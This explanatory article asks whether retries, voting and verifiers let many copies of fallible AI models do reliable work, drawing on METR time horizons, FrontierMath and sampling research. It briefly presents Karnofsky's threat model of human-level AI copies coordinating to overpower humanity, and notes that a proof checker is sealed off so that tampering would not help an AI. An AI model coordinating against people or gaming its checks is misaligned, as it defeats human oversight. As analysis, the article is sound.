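# Can many unreliable AI copies do reliable work? Voting, verification and retries

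## What is the claim that numbers can make up for unreliable AI workers?

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers. Anyone with the file and enough computer chips can run it many times at once, and each running instance is a copy. An employer has to find and teach human staff one by one, whereas copies need no further training and can all start on the same day. Several well-known arguments about powerful AI rest on this difference. They start from an estimate of how many copies a stock of chips could run and use it as a headcount.

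Critics object that copies of present-day models fail too often to count as workers. The usual reply is that failure matters less when labour is plentiful, because a copy can try again, several copies can vote on an answer, and some can check the others' work. How far that reply holds depends partly on probability and partly on how easily people or machines can recognise correct work.

### Counting the copies

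Developers use an enormous amount of computation once, to train a model, and comparatively little each second to run a copy of it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, based the best-known version of the argument on this imbalance in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He supposes that around 2036 a developer trains a single system that can do more or less any intellectual task a person could do remotely from a computer. He draws on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that estimates how much computing power such a system might need.

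Training takes about 10^30 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, or FLOP), and running one copy takes about 10^14 FLOP per second. Dividing the first by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time, or roughly 300 million years. The chips that trained the system could therefore run, in Karnofsky's words, "several hundred million copies for about a year each". By his comparison, that is over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, over a hundred times the American armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. He expects the population of copies to grow into the billions, because copies that do paid work could earn money to rent more chips and copies that do research could make each copy cheaper to run.

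Both inputs are rough estimates. Karnofsky's figure for the computing power needed to run a copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and his figure for training is about ten times the computing power she expects to be available in 2036. He adds, though, that her central assumptions would give even more copies. The conclusion tolerates a good deal of error. Even if the count were a hundred times too high, there would still be about three million copies, which he compares to the size of the American military.

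In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, expects that by about 2027 the resources used to train a model could run millions of copies of it. The copies could work independently on unrelated tasks, each taking in information and acting at 10 to 100 times human speed. He acknowledges that the physical world or slow software may limit their speed.

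Karnofsky's argument matters because it doesn't require superintelligence. He thinks AI copies no smarter than people could outnumber and out-resource humanity if they coordinated against it. But that conclusion depends on both the number of copies and how capable each one is, and he assumes that each is as capable as a person working remotely. Evidence about today's models can't refute an assumption about a future one, but it does bear on whether a developer with enough chips to run that many copies today or next year would have a workforce.

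### How often copies fail

An attempt is one complete try at a task by one copy. The success rate, p, is the probability that an attempt at a given task is correct. A person with a low p on most of a job's tasks would not keep the job for long, and people who test models against that standard find that they still fall short. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research institute that published the test. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models that top its index of general capability.

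OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the company's internal figures for its agents, which are models that carry out multi-step work with software tools. In October 2026 they succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success varied widely by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to users. The two averages had risen quickly, from 23% and 13% in March. But the agents still failed at more than half of the tasks in both groups, so it is unclear how much reliable work a hundred million copies could do.

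The most widely cited measure of reliability comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) proposed describing a model by its "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The paper put this at around 110 minutes for o3, then one of the strongest models. To estimate a model's horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon, which is always shorter, is the length at which it crosses 80%.

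Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Its 80% horizon was about 4 hours, according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* by the writer Ramez Naam, which takes the figure from METR's chart. So the model has an even chance of completing two days' work, and it still fails one time in five on half a day's work.

The 16-hour figure is uncertain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that carries the chart, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Too few of the tasks are hard enough to defeat the best models, so the results depend more on the choice of statistical method. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The human times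 are also biased, because METR averages only the successful attempts and the people it hires lack the background that a regular employee would bring to each task.

That missing background is one reason why the horizons look much shorter inside companies. Naam calculates from data released by Google and OpenAI that their models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Naam is arguing against forecasts of imminent superintelligence and chooses comparisons that suit his argument, but the direction of the gap doesn't surprise METR, because its own tasks are self-contained and scored automatically. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when judges looked at the work as a whole.

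### Why small errors add up

Long tasks go wrong partly because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of steps. If a job has 100 steps that must all go right, and a copy gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete the whole job only 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it will succeed 90% of the time. To succeed 99% of the time, it would need to get each step right 99.99% of the time, which means cutting its error rate per step from 1% to 0.01%.

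Real work is more forgiving than the simple model in one way, since a copy that notices a slip can go back and fix it. Even so, the simple model matches the measured horizons fairly well. If an AI has a 50% horizon of exactly 16 hours and fatal errors occur at a constant rate per hour of work, its 80% horizon would be a little over 5 hours, not far from the 4 on METR's chart. Alternatively, one can draw a curve of the kind METR uses through the two points, 50% at 16 hours and 80% at 4, and read off the task lengths at which the AI would succeed more than 80% of the time.

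| Success rate wanted | Task length if errors strike at a constant rate | Task length on a METR-style curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 4 hours |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 10 minutes |

The last row is a shaky extrapolation. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks, including very short ones. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model that manages ten-minute tasks 99% of the time may well manage half-hour tasks almost as often. Either way, an employer who wanted 99% reliability from a single attempt could only hand over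 tasks that take a person minutes, even though the system's headline figure is two working days.

### Retrying, voting and checking

One reply is that a developer can make up for unreliable AI workers by running more copies. In a footnote to his Cold Takes post, Karnofsky allows a similar trade, in which a developer might run fewer copies of a bigger model, or more copies of a smaller one, so long as their total output matches that of several hundred million roughly human-level copies. The claim about reliability is stronger, because it requires extra copies of the same fallible model to substitute for a better one.

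Suppose a family is unsure of the door code to its holiday cottage, and six relatives each write down the code they remember. Each relative represents an AI copy, and each written code is an attempt. Each relative has a 40% chance of being right (p = 0.4), and their memories fail independently. The keypad on the door is a verifier, meaning anything that accepts, rejects or scores an attempt. In AI work, the verifier may be a set of software tests, a program that checks mathematical proofs, another copy or a person.

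With these pieces the family has four ways to use its numbers:

- Retrying means making attempts until the verifier accepts one, as the relatives do if they stand at the door and type in one code after another.
- Voting, or self-consistency voting in full, means handing in the most frequent answer, here the code that appears on the most slips.
- Best-of-n means making n attempts and handing in the one that a verifier scores highest, as when an aunt who half remembers the code ranks the slips by how familiar they look.
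- Hierarchical review means that some copies do the work while others plan, check or correct it, as when a cousin goes through old letters to correct what the rest have written.

Coverage is the share of tasks on which at least one of n attempts is correct, whether or not anyone can tell which. The probability that all six relatives are wrong is 0.6^6, or about 5%, so coverage across many such families would be about 95%. Selection is choosing which answer to submit. At the keypad, the family can do this in a minute by trying each code. If they are at home instead and must post a single code to a friend who is going to the cottage, coverage is still about 95%, but a code drawn at random from the six slips lets the friend in only 40% of the time.

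The final success rate is coverage multiplied by the chance that selection finds a correct attempt when there is one. If the aunt picks the right code seven times in ten when it is among the suggestions, the friend gets in about 67% of the time. Sixty relatives would raise coverage to almost 100%, but they would also leave the aunt with about 36 wrong codes to reject instead of three or four. More attempts can raise coverage, but they don't by themselves improve selection. A developer who reports that one of a hundred copies solved a problem is therefore reporting coverage, not the final success rate.

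Estimates of coverage can be too high when they assume that attempts fail independently and at the same rate on every task. METR reports that GPT-5, a 2025 model with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate was about one half. If every task had carried a true 50% chance, six attempts would have solved 98% of them at least once. With METR's split, retrying helps only on the mixed third, so coverage stops at around two thirds. More attempts might raise that figure, though. METR usually runs each task six times, and a task with a 10% success rate would fail all six runs about half the time, so GPT-5 might have solved some of the tasks it "always" failed if it had been given fifty attempts.

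Newer results have the same ambiguity. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts in a test built on real spreadsheets and reports. That standard is demanding, and close to what an employer means by reliable. But we can't tell from this figure whether the model answered the other 37.5% of questions correctly four times out of five or never, and how much extra copies could help depends on which it was.

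Selection is the harder part wherever a wrong answer looks like a right one. OpenAI's agents need close supervision for this reason. Their work can appear finished but contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports. METR's update of November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, tried models on two kinds of work that call for judgement. The first was designing new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This was a failure of coverage, which no method of selection could have fixed. The second was scoring philosophical arguments, which is a verifier's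 job and so a test of selection, and the models did worse than people.

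## How much do repeated attempts help when success is cheap to check?

Choosing between attempts is easy with a cheap check, a verifier that is fast, inexpensive and almost always right, such as a proof checker or the keypad on the cottage door. The success rate from retrying is then roughly equal to coverage, so it depends on how fast coverage rises with the number of attempts.

### When every attempt has the same chance

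The calculation for the six relatives works for any success rate p and any number of attempts n. If the attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table gives coverage for a copy that nearly always succeeds, one that succeeds three times in ten and one that succeeds once in twenty.

| Attempts (n) | p = 0.9 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
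| 1 | 90% | 30% | 5% |
| 2 | 99% | 51% | 10% |
| 5 | 99.999% | 83% | 23% |
| 10 | over 99.999% | 97% | 40% |
| 100 | over 99.999% | over 99.999% | 99.4% |

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, reaching 99% reliability takes 2 attempts at p = 0.9, 13 at p = 0.3 and 90 at p = 0.05. For small p, the number needed is roughly 4.6 divided by p, so a copy that is half as good needs about twice as many attempts. Using more copies to make up for unreliability works best when success is as easy to check as it is with a keypad.

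But a developer has to know p to use the formula. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated computer networks, and in April 2026 it found that Claude Mythos Preview completed one of these in 3 out of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of the model completed it in 6 out of 10 in May. Ten runs give only a rough idea of p. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from 26% to 88%, so the results don't show for certain that the newer version is better.

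### Why real gains are slower

GPT-5's results on METR's tasks showed that success rates vary from task to task. Suppose a copy has a 50% chance of solving one task and a 4% chance of solving another, for an average of 27%. After ten attempts at each, it has a 99.9% chance of having solved the first task but only a 34% chance of having solved the second, so average coverage is 67%. Putting the 27% average into the formula would have given 96%, which is too high because most of the attempts at the easy task were unnecessary and ten were far too few for the hard one.

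Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that the formula gives an upper bound on coverage when applied to an average success rate. Real coverage equals this bound only if every task is equally hard.

The shortfall can be large. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examines Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024, on 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. The model's average success rate is 27% per attempt, which would give 96% coverage after ten attempts if all the problems were equally hard. With the model's actual success rate on each problem, coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems, about a third of the total.

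Many attempts can still solve a problem that the model almost never gets right, however. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), the source of Iyengar's data, had the model try each problem 10,000 times. At least one attempt was right on 83% of the problems after 100 attempts and on 98% after 10,000, although finding the right attempt without an answer key is a separate difficulty. If the model had had a 27% chance on every problem, the probability that a given problem would remain unsolved after 100 attempts would have been about one in 50 trillion, but 17% of them remained unsolved.

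*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the shape of this curve. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks exponentially, because each new attempt multiplies it by 1 − p. But the average of this chance over problems of different difficulty shrinks much more slowly, as a power law. The share of problems still unsolved after n attempts is roughly proportional to n^(−b), where b depends on the model and the set of problems.

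With exponential decline, halving the number of unsolved problems takes a fixed number of extra attempts, about two if p is 0.3. With a power law, the developer has to multiply the number of attempts by a fixed factor each time, which Bay and Yearick give as 2^(1/b). The factor is two if b is 1 and four if b is 0.5. A developer with b = 0.5 who has 40% of problems left after ten attempts will have about 20% left after 40, 10% after 160 and 5% after 640.

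After n attempts, the copies will have solved nearly every problem on which their success rate p is well above 1/n, so most of the remaining problems have a p of about 1/n or less. Further progress depends on how many problems have such low success rates, which is where the power law comes from.

In the simplest case, the success rate per attempt, p, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems. The average of (1 − p)^n is then exactly 1/(n + 1), so about 9% of problems are unsolved after 10 attempts and 1% after 100. That is a power law with b = 1. The average p here is one half, but if every problem had a p of one half, only 0.1% would be unsolved after 10 attempts.

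Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version. If the density of problems with success rate p behaves like p^(b − 1) as p approaches zero, the share still unsolved after n attempts falls as n^(−b). They also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law can only come from a density of this kind. Their theorems are strictly about the negative logarithm of coverage, which is almost the same as the unsolved share once coverage is high. When b is below 1, success rates are concentrated near zero and the unsolved share falls even more slowly. They tested this on 128 MATH problems with the Pythia models, a family of small models built for research. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, while the average across problems followed a power law.

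This makes coverage hard to forecast from a small trial, because it depends mostly on problems that the copies haven't solved yet. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest first estimating the spread of success rates, counting how many problems have no successes, then calculating the curve from it. On simulated data where the true b was known, this method's error in b was about a tenth of the error from extending the curve.

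### Code and proofs in 2024

Brown and colleagues made repeated attempts a standard subject of research with an experiment in which models made up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. Every attempt started from the same instructions and none could draw on another, so they differed only because a model chooses its words with some randomness. Besides the mathematics questions, the experiment used three sets of problems that came with an automatic check.

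The most realistic was SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 issues that users had reported in real open-source software. A copy had to edit the code, and the project's own tests checked whether the edit fixed the issue. With one attempt per issue, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a cheap open model, fixed 15.9% of the issues. With 250 attempts per issue, it fixed 56%, compared with the 43% that the best system of the time fixed with a single attempt.

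Reaching that coverage took 250 attempts per issue, however, because the issues varied in difficulty. If each issue had had the same 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, five attempts would have been enough for 58% coverage. Brown and colleagues report that five attempts solved only about 30%.

The gap was even wider on CodeContests, a set of programming competition problems. The success rate of Gemma-2B, a very small Google model, rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000, a 300-fold improvement that amounts to about ten of the 140 problems. If each attempt had had a 0.02% chance on every problem, 10,000 attempts would have solved about 86% of them.

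The third set had 130 mathematical statements to prove in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Two Llama-3 models made 10,000 attempts at each statement. With one attempt, both did worse than GPT-4o, a much stronger OpenAI model, but with enough attempts both did better than GPT-4o did with one. Coverage rose less regularly than on the other sets and didn't closely follow a simple curve.

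Lean comes very close to a perfect check, but software tests don't. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 34 of the 300 SWE-bench Lite issues sometimes passed and sometimes failed the same code. They ran those tests 11 times and took the majority verdict, and excluding the 34 issues made little difference to the results. Tests can also accept wrong code, which limits how much retrying can help, however many attempts the copies make. The tests also existed before the copies started work, whereas a developer with a newly reported bug may have to write the test first. The 56% figure doesn't include that work.

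### Tasks that no number of attempts reaches

Eight Pythia models also tried the programming competition problems, and none solved any of them in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues guess that the models had seen too little code in training.

If p is exactly zero on some tasks, coverage can't reach 100% however many copies there are. Bay and Yearick define the unreachable share as the fraction of tasks that a model never solves, and show that coverage rises towards 1 minus that share. If a model can't do a quarter of the tasks, coverage can't exceed 75%. The unreachable share depends on the model and its tools, not on the number of copies.

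The chance p that a single attempt succeeds is also difficult to measure, since by a statistical rule of thumb, n failures in a row show only that p is probably below 3/n. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems with unpublished answers, mostly large numbers or complicated expressions that a model is very unlikely to guess. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in one run, and it solved 39% at least once in four runs, 45% in 16 and 46% in 32. Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before, and Epoch estimated that the share solved at least once would never exceed 50%.

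Epoch then picked ten of the problems that no run had solved and had GPT-5 try each of them 100 more times. It solved none. This rules out there being many problems that GPT-5 could solve with a few more attempts, but it doesn't show that the ten were impossible for it. Epoch gives the example of a problem with ten steps, where the model has a 50% chance of getting each step right. Each attempt then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, and the model would need 709 attempts to have an even chance of solving the problem. If all ten problems had been like that, there would have been a 38% chance that all 1,000 of the extra attempts failed.

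Using different models helped only a little more than extra runs. All the runs Epoch had on file, across every model, solved 57% of the problems at least once. Epoch sorted those runs into six groups. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other group solved, while ChatGPT Agent, the only system with web search, solved 14 such problems. Models from different companies mostly succeed and fail on the same problems, so mixing them doesn't produce the independent attempts that the formula assumes.

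A better model can solve in one run problems that older models failed to solve in many. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a separate set of 48 especially hard problems, all earlier models together had solved 13. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro then solved 15 in a single run, including four that no model had solved before. This matters for arguments that rely on the number of copies, because more copies of last year's model would still have failed on most of those four problems.

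### Open problems in 2026

The best recent evidence on retrying when answers are easy to check comes from mathematics. Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) uses 68 conjectures that Bloom chose from the 652 problems on his list that were still open in August 2026. He looked for the most interesting and difficult ones, where a solution by a person would merit a paper in a leading journal.

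An AI system had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. During an attempt, it could write part of a proof, run Lean, read the error messages and try again until the budget ran out. Each attempt therefore included a lot of retrying, unlike the single answers that Brown and colleagues collected in 2024.

Of the five models Epoch ran, only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved any conjectures, and it resolved two. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varying set-ups, which brought its total to five. This cost over $220,000 in computing, compared with roughly $20,000 for the main run.

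The repeated attempts show how much the problems varied in difficulty. Astra resolved problem 74 in six attempts out of six and problem 126 in four out of four. It resolved problem 1, which Erdős first posed in 1931, in two attempts out of four, and problems 548 and 571 in one out of three each. It made two to five attempts on each of 56 other conjectures, and all 172 attempts failed. Retrying was therefore unnecessary for two problems, helped on three, and was useless at this scale for the other 56.

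Even this overstates the effect of extra attempts, because some of the extra money went to longer attempts instead of more of them. The solution to problem 571 cost $617 and the one to problem 548 cost $363, so neither would have fitted in the original budget. Astra had already disproved problem 1 in the main run, but that cost $405, and Epoch didn't count it.

The 172 failures also don't show that the other conjectures were out of Astra's reach. If each attempt had had a 1% chance of success, all 172 would have failed about 18% of the time. At that rate, Astra would need around 70 attempts at a conjecture to have an even chance of resolving it. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest systematically measuring how the number of solutions grows with the number of attempts and the budget for each.

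By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them from a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. So within weeks, others had solved at least a dozen of the problems that Astra had failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that AI companies usually publish their successes without the number of attempts or the amount of computing used, which makes it impossible to work out a success rate.

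The check was about as strict as any in use. Epoch passed each submission to Comparator, a program by the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator first confirms that the submission proves exactly the right statement and assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. It then runs the whole proof again through Lean's kernel, the small core program that verifies each step. These checks run on a separate, sealed-off system that receives only the text of the proof from the AI's system, so an AI would gain nothing by tampering with its own copy of Lean.

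A person still has to check that the Lean statement matches what the mathematicians meant. Google DeepMind's public library already had Lean versions of 50 of the conjectures, and Epoch used AI to write the other 18, which Bloom reviewed. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI said that errors might remain in those 18 and that it was looking for more experts to review them.

Putting work into a form that a machine can check may also be harder than doing the work. Epoch cites an earlier Erdős problem that an OpenAI model solved with an 18-page proof. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet written in Lean. An attempt can therefore count as a failure even if its argument is correct, and Adamczewski and Bloom warn that their scores may substantially understate the models' mathematical ability.

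## When does voting among copies work, and where does it stop helping?

Few tasks have an automatic way to check answers, such as a proof checker. When answers can't be checked easily, the simplest way to choose among several attempts is to let the copies vote. Voting only requires answers short enough for a program to tell whether two of them match, such as a number or a letter. How well it works depends on whether the copies that get a question wrong all make the same mistake.

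Each of the six relatives in the earlier example has a 40% chance of remembering the door code. If no two of them make the same mistake, the most common answer will be right about 80% of the time, twice as often as one relative's answer picked at random. But if the owner changed the lock last year and everyone who is wrong remembers the old code, the old code will usually win the vote, and asking more relatives makes that more likely.

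### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic result on voting in 1785. His jury theorem assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and that each voter independently has the same chance p of choosing the right one. If p is above one half, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the jury grows. If p is below one half, that chance approaches zero.

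With three voters at p = 0.9, all three are right 72.9% of the time (0.9^3) and exactly two are right 24.3% of the time (3 × 0.9^2 × 0.1), so the majority is right 97.2% of the time. The same calculation gives this table for other juries, all with an odd number of voters to avoid ties.

| Voters | p = 0.9 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 99.97% | 75% | 25% |
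| 101 | over 99.99% | 98% | 2% |

The last column corresponds to the family that remembers the old code. A jury of 101 people who are each right 40% of the time reaches the right verdict only about 2% of the time. If the same 101 people could each try a code at the keypad, they would almost certainly get in, because only one of them has to be right.

Bay and Yearick tested whether copies of a single model satisfy the independence assumption. They used records of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small Meta model that had made 256 attempts at each of 500 MATH problems in each of five sessions. The success rate on a given problem varied between sessions little more than it would by chance, so attempts at the same problem behave like independent draws.

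The other assumption, that p is above one half, is the problem. Human jurors differ, so a case that misleads one may not mislead the next. But if one copy has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly, so does every other copy given the same instructions.

Suppose a test has 100 questions with two possible answers each. Copies of a model are right 90% of the time on 60 of the questions and 45% of the time on the other 40, for an average of 72%. If they were right 72% of the time on every question, a majority vote among 101 copies would get practically all of them right. With the actual mix, the expected scores are much lower.

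| Votes per question | Right among the 60 easier questions | Right among the 40 harder questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0 | 18.0 | 72.0 |
| 5 | 59.5 | 16.3 | 75.8 |
| 25 | 60.0 | 12.3 | 72.3 |
| 101 | 60.0 | 6.2 | 66.2 |
| No limit | 60.0 | 0 | 60.0 |

A few votes raise the test score because voting quickly improves accuracy on the easier questions and slowly reduces it on the harder ones. By 25 votes the gain has almost vanished, and with 101 the score is lower than a single copy's.

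### Many possible answers

Most questions have more than two possible answers, so the right one can win a vote without a majority, as long as it gets more votes than any other answer. Suppose a model gives one answer 40% of the time, another 35% and a third 25%. A large enough vote will almost always return the 40% answer. If that answer is right, voting makes a reliable system out of copies that are each wrong 60% of the time. If the 35% answer is right, adding votes lowers accuracy, from 35% for a single attempt to less than 30% with 100 votes and about 5% with 800.

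Finding the most common answer also takes many votes when the runner-up is close behind. If a model splits 70 to 30 between two answers, about 15 votes are enough to find the more common one 95% of the time, but the 40/35/25 split takes around 800. *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Feng, Alonso and Odonnat, 2025) proves that if the leading answer has share p1 and the runner-up has share p2, the chance that x votes return something other than the leader shrinks roughly like e^(−mx), where m = (√p1 − √p2)^2. For the 40/35/25 split, m is about a fiftieth of its value for the 70/30 split.

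Bay and Yearick derive a ceiling on voting from the same reasoning. As the number of votes grows, the law of large numbers brings each answer's share of the votes closer to the probability that the model gives that answer, so the winner of a large vote is the model's most common answer. On any one question, the chance that the vote is right goes to 100% if the most common answer is right and to zero if it is wrong. The accuracy of a large vote over a set of questions is therefore the share of questions whose most common answer is right. That share depends on the model and the questions, so adding copies cannot raise it.

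On the remaining questions, extra votes do harm, because a small vote sometimes picks the right answer by luck and a larger one does so less often. Coverage on those same questions, the chance that at least one copy is right, still climbs towards 100% as the number of copies grows, provided that the model sometimes gives the right answer.

When wrong answers differ from one another, this ceiling can be much higher than Condorcet's two-answer case suggests. In the Llama-3.2-1B records, the model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but the right answer was the most common one on 45%. More than half of the problems that voting solved were therefore ones that a single copy usually got wrong.

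Voting can succeed on one question and fail on another that the model gets right almost as often. For *Best-of-∞*, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026) collected 85 answers from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, to each of the 30 questions in the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. Voting picked the right answer on question 13, where 20% of the answers were right, but a wrong answer on question 30, where 16% were right.

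Sometimes a simple check would have helped. Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model, answered question 22 correctly in 28% of its attempts, but its most common answer was 60671, and AIME answers are never larger than 999. A program that discarded impossible answers would have removed 60671, although another wrong answer might then have been the most common.

### Self-consistency voting and its plateau

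Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed self-consistency voting in 2022, soon after researchers found that models did better on word problems if they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Wang's group had a model write many such solutions to the same problem, then took a vote on the final answers alone. They reasoned that different correct solutions lead to the same answer, whereas mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) reports that 40 votes raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

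Two years later, Brown and colleagues looked for where such gains stop. They tested three methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attempts at the 128 MATH problems. The first was the plain vote. The other two used a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers. One chose the attempt with the highest score, and the other weighted each attempt's vote by its score.

All three methods levelled off at around 100 attempts. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage rose from 83% to 98%, but the best result from any of the methods rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%, or about one more problem. On 57% of the problems, the best method submitted a wrong answer even though at least one of the 10,000 attempts was right.

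Those right answers seem to have come mostly from sound reasoning, not lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the model's solutions to GSM8K problems, all with correct final answers, and judged the reasoning sound in more than 90% of them. The results were similar on problems that the model rarely got right. A better verifier could therefore have used the reasoning to help identify correct answers, whereas a vote only counts how often each answer appears.

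Bay and Yearick found the same pattern when they reanalysed two sets of published records in 2026. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had at least one right answer to every problem in 10,000 attempts, but voting levelled off at 87%. On the 500 MATH problems, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had at least one right answer to 88% of them in 256 attempts. Voting levelled off at 45% after about 64 attempts, which was still much better than the 27% the model scored with a single attempt.

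These records come from small models that Meta released in 2024. The ceiling applies to any model, but how far it is below coverage depends on how often the model's most common answer is wrong. That should happen less often with better models.

### Newer and stronger models

Komiyama and colleagues ran 11 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, most of them from 2025, and used at least 80 answers per question to estimate how accurate a vote among unlimited answers would be. The unlimited vote did better than a single attempt in all 35 pairings of a model and a test. The gains ranged from 0.3 points for a model already at 94.7% to 23 points for one that started at 37%. The figures leave out answers that the researchers' software couldn't read, which inflates the scores of some of the weaker models.

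The gap between coverage and voting is smaller for these models than for the 2024 ones, but it hasn't closed. On the 2025 AIME, GPT-OSS-20B answered 29 of the 30 questions correctly at least once, and voting got 27 right. Phi-4-reasoning also answered 29 correctly at least once in 160 attempts per question, and voting got 25 right.

There was one question that neither model ever got right. The correct answer was 735, but both models answered 147 most often, even though different companies had trained them. Mixing the two models would therefore not have helped on that question.

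Komiyama and colleagues also compared a vote of five with a single attempt and with a perfect selector, which would hand in a right answer whenever one of the five was right. These are their results for GPT-OSS-20B, with margins of error of up to about three points:

| Test | One attempt | Vote of five | Perfect choice from five |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.2% | 88.1% | 91.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 76.3% | 85.4% | 91.0% |
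| MATH (500 problems) | 93.9% | 95.3% | 95.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 67.7% | 70.1% | 86.0% |

On the three mathematics tests, voting achieved more than half of the gain possible with a perfect selector. It achieved almost none of that gain on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. This is partly because coverage means less on a multiple-choice test, since five blind guesses would include the right option 76% of the time. Each question also has only three wrong options, so copies that make mistakes often choose the same one.

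Feng and colleagues suggest this second explanation for a similar result. In their own tests, accuracy rose steadily with the number of votes when answers were free-form. On multiple-choice tests it often rose and then fell, as in the example with 100 questions.

Mehta tested voting with four models that were near the frontier at the start of 2026. Each model answered 100 GSM8K problems with 1, 5 and 20 votes per problem.

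| Model | 1 vote | 5 votes | 20 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 90% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 74.3% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 86% | 83% |

Mehta concludes that voting helps some models and harms others, but the evidence is weak. Of the eight comparisons with a single vote, only GPT-5.2's gain at five votes was statistically significant, and eight comparisons would produce at least one such result about a third of the time even if voting did nothing. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 also scored only 78% on grade-school problems, which is odd when DeepSeek's model scored 98%. The software may have misread their answers, because it took the last number in the response when it found no clearly marked answer. One reported score, 74.3%, is impossible on 100 problems.

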